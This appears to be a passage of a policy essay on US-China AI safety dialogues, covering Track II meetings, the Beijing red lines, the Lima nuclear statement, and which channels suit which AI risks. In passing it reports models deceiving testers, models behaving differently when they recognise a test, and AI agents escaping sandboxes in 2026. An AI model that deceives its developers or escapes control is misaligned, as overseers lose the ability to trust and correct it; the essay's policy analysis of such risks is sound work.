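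MacCarthy and Schonander also say that the series helped lay the groundwork for the official talks in Geneva in May 2024, which Hass calls "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". Both accounts could be right. The experts may well have persuaded the two governments that AI was worth a meeting, but they could not set the agenda or choose the delegations, and that was where the Geneva talks went wrong.

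The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more scientific. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first one in 2023. Unlike most Track II groups, these scientists publish a signed statement.

| Meeting | What the participants called for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Registration of the most capable models; at least a third of AI research budgets for safety |
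| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their developers |
| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements to prepare for AI emergencies; safety guarantees from developers; research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Proof of safety before release; red lines that others can verify |

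The Beijing red lines are specific enough for a government to use, but they included no means of enforcement, and a developer would still need to define each term. For example, current models already deceive testers in some experiments, so a strict reading of the last red line, on deception, would probably rule out many products now on sale.

The Chinese signatories are well connected at home. Yao, who won the Turing Award in computer science, is associated with the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment notes that China has also begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. The same people have argued for safety abroad and at home, which is one plausible way a dialogue could have an effect without an agreement between governments.

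The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation that works mostly on conflicts in the Middle East, convened the talks, and the American, British and Chinese governments knew about them. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance did not attend, nor did Google DeepMind, although it received a briefing.

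According to the newspaper, the participants discussed technical cooperation and policy proposals that contributed to the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. They do not appear to have published a joint text. The meetings included engineers with direct knowledge of unreleased Western models, whom most Track II groups cannot bring in, but nobody from a leading Chinese developer attended to offer comparable knowledge.

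Scott Singer convenes another series of Track II meetings for the Carnegie Endowment. Before the Beijing summit, he wrote that 2026 was a much better time for official AI diplomacy than 2024. Other groups travel to China for talks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes how three American researchers spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control. They came home convinced that there was a basis for a structured dialogue. Their trip ended about two weeks before Trump and Xi agreed to start one. That was too late to have caused the decision, but it left time for the researchers to tell American officials what Chinese experts were worried about.

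### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments reported the commitment in their accounts of the meeting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites Politico's report of the agreement. Supporters of Track II mention this result most often. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in dialogues on military AI, told NPR that it "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at the Track II level.

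The experts had been discussing military AI for years by then. The Brookings–Tsinghua series was five years old, and Shanahan says this very topic had come up repeatedly in the talks he knew. But the idea can also be traced through official and semi-official American documents. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The next year the United States, Britain and France made such a statement together, and the Pentagon put the policy into its Nuclear Posture Review.

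China took longer to agree that humans should control nuclear weapons. Shortly before the Woodside summit in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi would pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads. At the summit they agreed only to hold talks on AI. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western commitment. In September, at a summit in Seoul, about sixty countries endorsed a document on military AI that included human control of nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse it. Xi accepted the principle two months later in Lima.

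A sceptic can explain all of this without Track II. No nuclear power is known to have wanted a machine to decide when to start a nuclear war, and China had particular reasons to reject the idea. The Communist Party keeps tight control over the weapons, and China has promised since 1964 not to use them first, so its leaders should have less need for a system that reacts within minutes. On this view, the Lima agreement required neither side to give anything up. Biden was about to leave office and wanted a result from his last meeting with Xi, and Xi could give him one without changing China's plans.

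That explains why an agreement was possible better than it explains the delay. If China already held the policy and saw no harm in saying so, it could have accepted the sentence at Woodside. Chinese officials evidently had some objection to stating the policy, if not to the policy itself. They may have suspected that the statement would lead to demands for information about their growing nuclear arsenal, a subject on which they had refused to continue talks that July. They may also have disliked adopting language that the United States and its allies had already written. Private conversations between experts are a good way to deal with such suspicions, because a Chinese participant can ask what the Americans really want and report the answer.

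But official talks could have produced the same result. Concordia AI's newsletter credits the Geneva meeting, and senior officials on both sides also met several times in 2024. The comparison with Russia also does little to show whether the expert talks mattered. Russia had received the same American request and did not follow China, and contacts between American and Russian experts had shrunk since the invasion of Ukraine, but so had almost every other form of contact between the two countries.

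Showing that Track II made the difference would require evidence from the people who made the decision, such as a Chinese official's account of changing his mind after reading a report of an expert meeting, or a briefing paper that used a draft from a dialogue. Shanahan's testimony comes from a participant. Beran's account of the military talks is stronger evidence for the method, because she was the official who carried ideas in both directions, but it concerns a different agreement. The phrase "only possible" therefore seems too strong. Track II probably helped Chinese officials see the sentence as harmless, but the decision to accept it in November 2024 depended on politics that experts did not control.

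The Lima sentence is also narrower than the American policy it came from. The 2022 American, British and French statement covered all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. If a president ordered a strike because an AI system had mistaken a flock of birds for incoming missiles, the decision would still meet the Lima standard of human control. Experts could address that gap next by discussing which parts of an early-warning system should never depend on a model alone.

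### The request in Singapore

At a closed-door meeting in Singapore in 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed people from Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, and they refused. The New York Times reported this the following month. Telecom Live's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model*, a summary of that report, says the Carnegie Endowment hosted the meeting as a Track II dialogue. The exchange alarmed officials at the National Security Council. American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

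Unnamed officials inferred the last claim. They may have had intelligence to support it, or they may only have assumed that no Chinese think tank would act alone. If they were right, the request was close to an official approach through an unofficial person. That would not be improper, since the United States had used Track II in a similar way after 2022, and it would be understandable, since there was then no official AI dialogue in which China could ask about the model.

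The Chinese side got a clear answer quickly and without a diplomatic incident at the meeting, but it could not get the access to Mythos that it wanted. Only Anthropic could grant that access, and the company would have been foolish to do so over the objections of its own government. Even a sympathetic Anthropic employee could not have promised it, and the other experts at the meeting had no more access to the model than the person asking. Track II talks can explain why a government is afraid of a model, but they cannot let that government examine the model or give it a reason to stop being afraid. By August, Chinese officials were still worried about the cyber capabilities of American frontier models, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

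Confidentiality also failed when a question asked at a private meeting reached the White House and then a newspaper. Future participants will think harder before asking anything. American developers have particular reason to be careful, because in the same year the government showed that it could take their models off the market. A company may decide not to send an engineer to Singapore because of the suspicion it could attract.

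A more limited request might have succeeded. The Chinese participants could have asked Anthropic how it tests a model's hacking skills, or what would have to change before it could report flaws in Chinese software to the makers. China's disclosure rule hinders such reports, and experts can examine this kind of obstacle before officials have to negotiate about it.

### What critics doubt

People who attend Track II meetings mostly believe in them already. An American who thinks every conversation with China helps Chinese intelligence will decline the invitation, and a Chinese security official who thinks the same about the United States will not get permission to attend. The same scientists also take part in one series of meetings after another. Sacks reports a sense of "shared vulnerability", and Shanahan says the Chinese side now seems readier to talk although it sees itself as the underdog,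 but both are describing people who chose to attend.

Their impression has some support from outside the meetings. According to Concordia AI, China's AI regulator drew attention in September 2026 to loss of control and to the combination of AI and biology. Still, participants can overestimate how widely their views are shared at home. Convenors could reduce this problem by inviting informed sceptics, and having to answer them would also lead to better proposals. One such sceptic is James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China. He said at the Brookings event where Chan also spoke that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data.

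A second complaint is that the participants cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. This is true, but it also lets them explore ideas that an official would have to reject. Their lack of authority is a serious weakness only if the purpose is an agreement between governments. Sheehan argues in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that for now the most important steps on AI safety will be domestic ones. If he is right, the talks can be useful without leading to a treaty, for example when an engineer learns a better test in Shanghai and uses it in San Francisco, or when a Chinese professor persuades a standards committee to add a test for dangerous capabilities.

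The engineer in that example could also give away something dangerous, since better methods for measuring a model's skill at hacking are useful to anyone who wants to improve that skill. Convenors can reduce the danger by choosing subjects carefully. China Daily reports that Sheehan suggested technical exchanges on evaluating loss of control, on testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and on building sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run risky experiments. Sandboxes are an attractive subject after their failures in the summer of 2026, because Americans are safer when a Chinese developer's test stays inside its sandbox. Even this subject carries a small risk, because a developer with a secure sandbox can train and test more dangerous skills in it. Discussing only public incidents leaks very little, but it teaches experienced engineers less than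 a frank account of a failure they have not read about.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can measure the influence of these talks. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says that unofficial dialogues have informed official negotiations, and cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements. Convenors have a reason to repeat such claims when they ask foundations for money, and they rarely publicise proposals that had no effect. Secrecy lets participants speak candidly, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing evidence of whether officials listened.

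Similar wording is weak evidence of influence. The scientists in Venice called for international preparation for AI emergencies in September 2024, and the United States and China agreed on an alert channel for AI incidents in September 2026. But several think tanks had proposed similar arrangements, crisis hotlines had existed since the 1960s, and the AI agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 gave both governments a much more immediate reason to act. It is also hard to attribute later company commitments to the red lines from Beijing. Two months after the scientists met there, sixteen companies promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already published policies based on thresholds in 2023.

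Convenors could make their influence easier to judge by publishing dated proposals, even if the discussion stays private, and by asking former officials a few years later which ones they used. Beran has given such an account of the military talks. A few more, including some from Chinese officials, would be better evidence of whether Track II works than another joint statement.

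## Which channel suits which risk

An expert who has agreed with a Chinese colleague on how to test a model needs an official at home who can use what they agreed. In both countries, that official is hard to identify. The Asia Society divides the work of governing frontier AI into five functions: evaluating models, judging threats to national security, weighing the effects on industry, dealing with other governments, and getting a decision from top leaders. Neither country has put all five in one place.

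In the United States, CAISI evaluates models and knows the developers well, but it can only make recommendations. The NSA has classified information, skilled staff and political influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice for early talks with China. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director has tried to take the lead on frontier models, although its usual work is protecting networks. The State Department has a bureau for arms control and strategic stability, but the bureau does not test models. Bessent has access to the president, but his staff is small.

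In China, the Cyberspace Administration registers AI services, but its main job is to control online information. Other ministries cover industrial standards, economic planning, cybercrime and espionage. The Foreign Ministry represents China abroad but cannot direct these bodies, and it relies on outside scholars for technical advice. Some of the best testers work at Shanghai AI Lab, a member of the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association, a network of institutions, does not test models itself. Chinese testers seem to have no equivalent of the American arrangements for testing models with classified information.

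If CAISI wanted to compare results with a Chinese counterpart, Shanghai AI Lab could therefore give it a good technical answer, but no ministry would have to act on it. The Asia Society hopes the official talks will push Beijing to give a few of the association's members real power. That could happen, since governments sometimes create an office because they need someone to represent them in talks. But almost seven months after the Beijing summit, neither government appears to have named a technical body to lead its side.

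Xiao also writes of an "expertise-authority gap", but she means the distance between government and the companies, universities and safety organisations that understand the models. The Asia Society also sees a gap within government. Hiring more engineers into government would narrow the gap Xiao describes, but it would do much less to narrow the internal one if they all joined an agency without power.

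### Four questions to ask

IAPS proposed that Track II groups discuss which AI risks governments should handle at home and which internationally. Four questions help to decide that and to choose a channel: who knows enough to judge the risk, who can make the people concerned act, how much damage a leak would do, and how soon someone must respond.

Track II will often be enough if the knowledge is not secret and nobody has to promise anything. Subjects that involve a company's unreleased model or a government's secrets should start with developer consultation. Promises on behalf of a country require official talks, and anything that needs an answer within hours requires a communication line that officials have already set up.

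| Subject | Who has the knowledge | Who can bind | Sensitivity | Speed needed | Suitable channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing methods | Developers, testing institutes, some academics | Governments, if they want to make tests compulsory | Low for general methods, high for dangerous test questions | Months | Track II, then an official technical group |
| CBRN misuse | Weapons agencies, biologists, developers | Each government, over its own developers | Very high | Months; hours if there is a plot | Developer consultation, then official talks about procedure |
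| AI-enabled cyberattacks | Developers, security companies, intelligence agencies | Governments, though software makers have to fix the flaws | High until a flaw is fixed | Hours or days | Developer-to-developer channels for flaws, official talks about forbidden targets |
| Loss of control | Developers' safety teams, some academics | The developer and its government | Mixed | Years for research, minutes for an escape | Track II and published research; the alert line in an emergency |
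| Open-weight releases | The developer; after release, anyone | The developer's government, before release | Low after release | Before the release date | Testing at home, using methods discussed in Track II |
| Incident warnings | The company that ran the model | Governments | Moderate | Hours | The alert line, with developers supplying the facts |
| Limits on the pace of development | Developers, chip makers, data centre operators | Governments | High, because checks could reveal training plans | Months or years | Official talks, after experts have worked out how to check compliance |

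Most rows name more than one channel because the people who understand a problem can seldom settle it themselves. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* argues that unofficial channels could achieve much more than the official dialogue because officials face political constraints. That is plausible for testing methods and for research on loss of control, but academics cannot guarantee that the alert line will be staffed at night.

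Cyberattacks are harder to assign to a channel than the table suggests. Xiao proposes that the two governments identify categories of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled operations. Officials could discuss whether attacks on hospitals belong on such a list without knowing much about AI models. But both governments have hackers, and American officials accuse China's hackers of preparing to disrupt American infrastructure. The two governments would find it much easier to agree that criminals must not attack a power grid than to rule out such attacks by their own hackers.

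### How weapons knowledge could pass between channels

The Asia Society thinks CBRN misuse may be the easiest subject for early technical exchange, since neither government wants such weapons to spread to third parties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already forbids both from helping non-nuclear states build nuclear weapons, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every country to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

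The NNSA's list of warning signs let Anthropic build its nuclear classifier without seeing the secrets behind the list. American officials should not share the list with China, because signs that someone is working on a weapon are also hints about which steps matter in building one.

China doesn't need the list either, because it has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and its scientists could write their own. The procedure would be more useful to China: how to decide what a company may see, how to produce test prompts without reading customers' conversations, and how to measure false alarms. An American could explain this without revealing anything about warheads.

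The procedure would have to pass through several channels. The NNSA and Anthropic know from experience what worked and what did not. American officials would decide which parts could leave the country, and engineers could then explain those parts at a Track II meeting, since nothing in them would be secret. The difficult step would come in China, where someone would have to bring weapons scientists and AI companies together. A professor who attended the meeting probably could not arrange that, but a vice-premier could, so official talks would also need to cover the subject.

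In the 1990s, laboratories from the American and Chinese nuclear weapons programmes cooperated on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, and they held a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. The cooperation collapsed soon afterwards, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, though the project itself had dealt with locks, sensors and record-keeping. A modern version would be just as exposed to a spying scandal, which is a good reason to write the procedure down early and in a form that each side can use alone.

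Biology is less suited to this arrangement. Much of the dangerous knowledge is in published papers and university laboratories, so no single agency can draw up an authoritative list. A good test question about a pathogen may also teach its reader something. For that reason, Singer would keep specialised biological knowledge out of the exchange. The two sides could still compare how they recruit testers, what they count as meaningful help to a novice, and what a developer does when a model fails.

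If police in one country discovered that someone was using the other country's model to make a weapon, they would need the developer's records that day, and months of technical exchange would not help. Such a case is a job for police and intelligence services. They could use the alert line to find the right contact, but they would need a separate arrangement for handing over the records.

### Models that anyone can download

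Open-weight models are a harder case because the chance to control them ends on the day of release. CAISI can download a new Chinese model and find within days that it is dangerous, but by then it is too late to control that version.

Useful knowledge therefore has to reach China before the model is finished. American and Chinese experts could discuss how to test for a dangerous capability while leaving out the most sensitive questions. Chinese evaluators could then run the test themselves, without showing the Americans an unreleased model. The Chinese government would still have to decide what happens when a model fails, since its existing registration tests mostly cover other dangers. No Track II group can make that decision, and American pressure on the government to make it could easily backfire, as MacCarthy and Schonander warn.

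The same paper suggests making open models safer as an area for joint work. Anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards by training it further, and nobody has found a reliable way to prevent this. Progress would help both countries, since American companies publish open-weight models too.

The chances of agreement probably depend on the risk. A developer can leave some hazardous biology out of the training data without losing many customers. It can't do the same with hacking, because the skills used to find a flaw in a bank's software also help programmers fix it. A Chinese company asked to withhold a model that is good at finding flaws would see this as a request to withhold a good programming model. Governments could reasonably start by testing whether open models from both countries help people make biological weapons, and address hacking later.

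There are some signs that Beijing might listen. The Center for American Progress reports that some experts read Xi's July speech in Shanghai, with its call for "secure and controllable" AI, as a hint that China might restrict open models if security problems arose. Xi did not say so, and he strongly promoted openness in the same speech.

### What the documents and the practitioners suggest

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares more than 40 policy and company documents from the United States and China, in their original languages, to find common ground. It finds considerable overlap in concerns about whether AI systems are reliable and whether outsiders can understand how they work. Documents from both countries also favour involving many groups in governance and describe AI as a tool for improving safety.

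Shared wording is a useful place to start, but it is little evidence of whether two governments would agree in practice. Kimmel points out that "secure and controllable" can mean protecting users from a faulty product or protecting Chinese technology from foreigners. The comparison also predates Claude Mythos and the escapes of summer 2026, which changed what officials on both sides worry about. A government may also leave a subject out of its published documents because the subject is important.

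Kimmel took some of the twelve topics for his survey from that study and others from coverage of the planned dialogue. He surveyed seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people from Track II or AI safety. They rated each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress, and separately for value in reducing serious risks.

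Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable but differed over how feasible it was. The former officials put only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and saw the topics as more urgent.

Each group may be generalising from its own experience, since the former officials have watched promising talks fail and the others have met Chinese experts who take AI risk seriously. Officials who dealt with China before 2025 might underestimate how much Mythos changed the discussions. People who have built their careers on Track II have a motive to believe it produces results.

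With so few respondents, one person's answer can noticeably change a topic's score. Suppose that 50% corresponds to an average of 3 on the five-point scale. If seven officials rated a topic at 2.9 on average and one of them changed a 2 to a 4, the average would rise to almost 3.2 and the topic would join the feasible list. All thirteen respondents came through Kimmel's contacts, and none was a serving Chinese official, whose opinion of feasibility would matter most. The survey is good evidence that experienced people disagree, but it is weak evidence for the exact ranking of the topics.

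Kimmel notes that repairing open-source software might benefit from a statement of principles but would require close cooperation. It is still an interesting choice because a repair protects both countries, which run the same code in banks, hospitals and telephone networks.

### Rival ideas of what the talks are for

Much of the disagreement among American analysts is over whether either country's safety measures should depend on the other's. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, says they should not. Under his approach, "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces risks because doing so serves its own security, and talks between them help both do it better. If Chinese officials offered safety measures only in return for chips, he would walk away, because a government that treats safety as a concession will do it badly.

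Sheehan wants the talks to build each side's confidence that the other understands a danger. An American cannot simply believe a Chinese official who says that China takes loss of control very seriously, but a few detailed questions will usually show whether anyone has thought about the problem. Sheehan also expects the United States to learn from China, whose regulators have four years' experience of registering and testing models and whose newer rules cover companion chatbots, agents and labels for AI-generated content. He does not recommend copying a system built partly for censorship, but Americans now arguing over how to review new models could learn from how China organises its reviews.

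MacCarthy and Schonander adopt the parallel approach and narrow it further. They want government specialists to meet regularly and share methods for a short list of risks: cyberattacks, weapons, and failures such as defective code in critical infrastructure. Red lines might follow once some trust exists. They cite the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a model because, in their view, the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce a policy that each already wanted.

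Paul Triolo went further, suggesting that the governments could create a "crisis management mechanism" and define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Two months later the governments agreed on an alert channel, so part of his proposal proved feasible. They have not agreed on red lines, unless one counts the understanding on military decisions that AsiaOne reported in November, and nobody has published its terms.

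The most demanding aim is a deal that limits what both countries can do. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, wants one eventually but thinks Beijing would not accept it now, or keep to it if it did. He considers three ways to change that. Washington could loosen chip controls and hope for good faith, wait for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban Missile Crisis, or, as he prefers, apply "maximum pressure" by tightening the controls. Writing before the May summit, he estimated the American lead at eight months and thought strict controls could stretch it to 18 to 24 months. He expected that China would then have good reason to accept mutual limits, because it would fear what American models could do.

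The historical evidence for this idea is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons. But in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the Soviets rejected a plan for international control of atomic energy and built their own bomb. Kimmel thinks China is doing something similar today by racing towards nuclear parity instead of negotiating while it is behind. If Chinese leaders think about AI as they do about warheads, a wider gap might make them try harder to close it.

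McGuire also says that nobody could verify an agreement today, yet he expects China to comply later because superior American models would help to detect cheating. A better model might help analysts to search satellite images or intercepted messages, but it would not obviously reveal what a hidden data centre was training. His doubt that anyone could verify an agreement today is easier to accept. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes American experts as divided over whether talks require tight controls or looser ones. While they disagree, Chinese officials have a reason to wait and see which side wins.

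R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, objects to binding limits altogether in *AI Dialogue with China*. It cites Japan, which abandoned the naval limits of 1922 after other navies had spent years planning around them, and the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building a huge weapons programme. An AI agreement might fail in either way, since inspectors have nothing like a battleship's tonnage to measure.

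The Soviet case is alarming, but it does not show that the treaty constrained the United States. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, because he thought the United States did not need them. Giving them up suited American interests whatever the Soviet Union did. This is Sheehan's argument in another setting, and it works for safety measures that a country would want anyway, but not for a slowdown, where a developer that waits may lose its place to one that does not. Sheehan accepts that his approach may prove insufficient, and it is most likely to fail at limiting the pace of development.

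Some critics doubt that talks with China have any value. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* summarises their case that Beijing has often been deceptive in military talks and arms control, and may use a dialogue as cover for complaints about export controls. Kimmel adds that long negotiations delay changes to the status quo, and that China wants this delay in some areas. This is a good argument against postponing safety rules or export controls until the talks produce something, but a weaker one against meetings that don't postpone anything.

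Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, gives a less idealistic reason to meet. She says in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that talking shows Americans where China is going with AI, and asks how else the United States could understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her candour may persuade a sceptic in Washington, but it will also confirm a Chinese security official's opinion of why the Americans want to meet.

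### What Chinese experts propose

Xiao sorts the agenda by type of risk. She considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, which would cover weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and compatible watermarks for AI-generated content. For malfunctions, she proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly to discuss testing before release, incident reporting and the classification of risks. She thinks social effects, such as harm to children and lost jobs, may be the least sensitive subject and so an easy place to show goodwill. However, agreement on social effects would do little to prepare either government for an AI agent that escapes human control.

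Sun Chenghao, her colleague at Tsinghua, would build on the Lima statement by asking Britain, France and Russia to join it, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He would also have American and Chinese experts work out in detail how to assess AI in nuclear command systems. He thinks a total ban on AI in those systems is unrealistic, which makes the details more important. For example, software that sorts radar signals would need a different rule from software that recommends a response.

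The same newsletter reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants developing countries to be included. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy think tank, argues that only China and the United States have the resources to lead the world towards effective governance. These positions are hard to combine, because two governments can agree on an alert procedure much faster than a hundred can, but other countries would then have no say in it. Tsinghua CISS also recommends confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber stability, subjects that the published September texts on AI do not mention.

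The harshest Chinese condition came in a post by the CCTV-affiliated account, which demanded proof that American companies face the same rules. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes this as a precondition for any "substantive" talks. But the post also raised the possibility of joint testing for capabilities that could cause serious harm. The Center for American Progress thinks the demand for proof is easier to meet than it sounds, because American authorities have already restricted American models and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. A critic in Beijing could object that the main American review framework is still secret.

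These proposals resemble Sheehan's and those of MacCarthy and Schonander in favoring narrow subjects and technical exchange over a grand bargain. The Chinese writers put more weight on equal treatment. They object less to testing than to the prospect of Americans writing the tests and grading the results. A joint group could address much of that objection by letting each side propose tests and run them on its own models.

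### Should developers sit in the official talks?

Triolo wants to bring "lab-level expertise into the room". MacCarthy and Schonander would staff the talks with specialists from government agencies, and Singer would have officials consult developers outside the talks. The Center for American Progress proposes a working group that includes companies, scientists and safety organisations from both countries.

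Developers are best placed to discuss incidents that happened to them. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Americans open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and let the Chinese ask questions. A Treasury official could read out a summary, but only the engineers who watched the agents could answer probing questions about why nobody stopped them sooner.

But OpenAI's engineers would be discussing an incident that several state attorneys general are investigating, so the company's lawyers would want to approve every answer. Developers also have their own aims in China policy. Anthropic supports tight chip controls, and three of the largest American companies share information about Chinese distillation. A company in the delegation could steer the talks towards its own grievances or learn something useful about a competitor. Including Anthropic would add another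 difficulty, because it has been in dispute with the US government for much of 2026.

The Chinese government would face similar choices. DeepSeek and Z.ai know more about their models than any ministry does, but they compete with each other, and the state has already discouraged leading researchers from travelling to the United States. If only American companies attended, Chinese officials would learn a lot about American models while revealing little about their own.

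The nuclear test ban talks set a precedent for separating the experts from the negotiators. In the summer of 1958, before the talks began, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva to work out how to detect explosions. They agreed on a network of about 170 monitoring posts, and political negotiations began that autumn. Then new American data showed that underground tests were harder to detect than the scientists had thought, and the Soviet side resisted reopening the question. Experts can give AI negotiators a common starting point too, but the technology changes monthly, so that starting point has to be open to revision.

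The best arrangement for AI is probably similar. Officials would lead the delegations and make any promises. Engineers from AI developers would attend separate technical sessions, each on a particular subject, after agreeing with their government on what they may discuss. To limit the advantage to any one company, different companies could attend different sessions, and both governments could publish the participants' names.

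Smaller developers and outside scientists could contribute earlier if officials asked for public comments on the agenda, as Kimmel recommends. Washington did this after the May summit when it was planning a US-China Board of Trade. Officials could ask what warning signs people see in the latest open-weight models, or which safety measures would fail without the other country's cooperation. Large companies would no doubt still send the longest answers.

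### How much capability is safety worth?

Sheehan's rule of thumb for deciding which techniques to share is to weigh how much safer they make a model against how much more capable they make it. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Where direct technical exchange is too risky, he suggests the two sides discuss their general approach to testing instead.

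Suppose, for illustration, that a technique would cut the expected harm to Americans from accidents with Chinese models by 25% and raise the expected harm from China's deliberate use of those models by 2%. Sharing it would make Americans safer unless the expected harm from deliberate use was more than 12.5 times that from accidents. Sheehan and McGuire could accept both percentages and still disagree about sharing the technique, because McGuire expects Chinese cyberattacks and military operations that use AI to become perhaps the largest threat to American security.

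Nobody can measure either percentage with much confidence. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell to the public, a gain few would have put as low as 2%. The calculation should leave out anything the other side could easily discover alone or read in a published paper, since withholding it would protect very little.

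*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies dangers that Sheehan's rule does not fully cover. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help a rival more than oneself. It might also expose sensitive information about a strategic technology, or give a participant a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared testing software. A technique could satisfy Sheehan's rule and still be a bad subject for a joint project if the engineers had to open their company's systems to work on it.

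Common formats for reporting incidents do well on most of these counts. The paper describes verification, or checking what another party is doing with its AI systems, as one of the more suitable areas for cooperation. A method for confirming how much computing power a training run used would not make anyone's model more capable, and the two governments would need one before they could agree on any limit to the pace of development.
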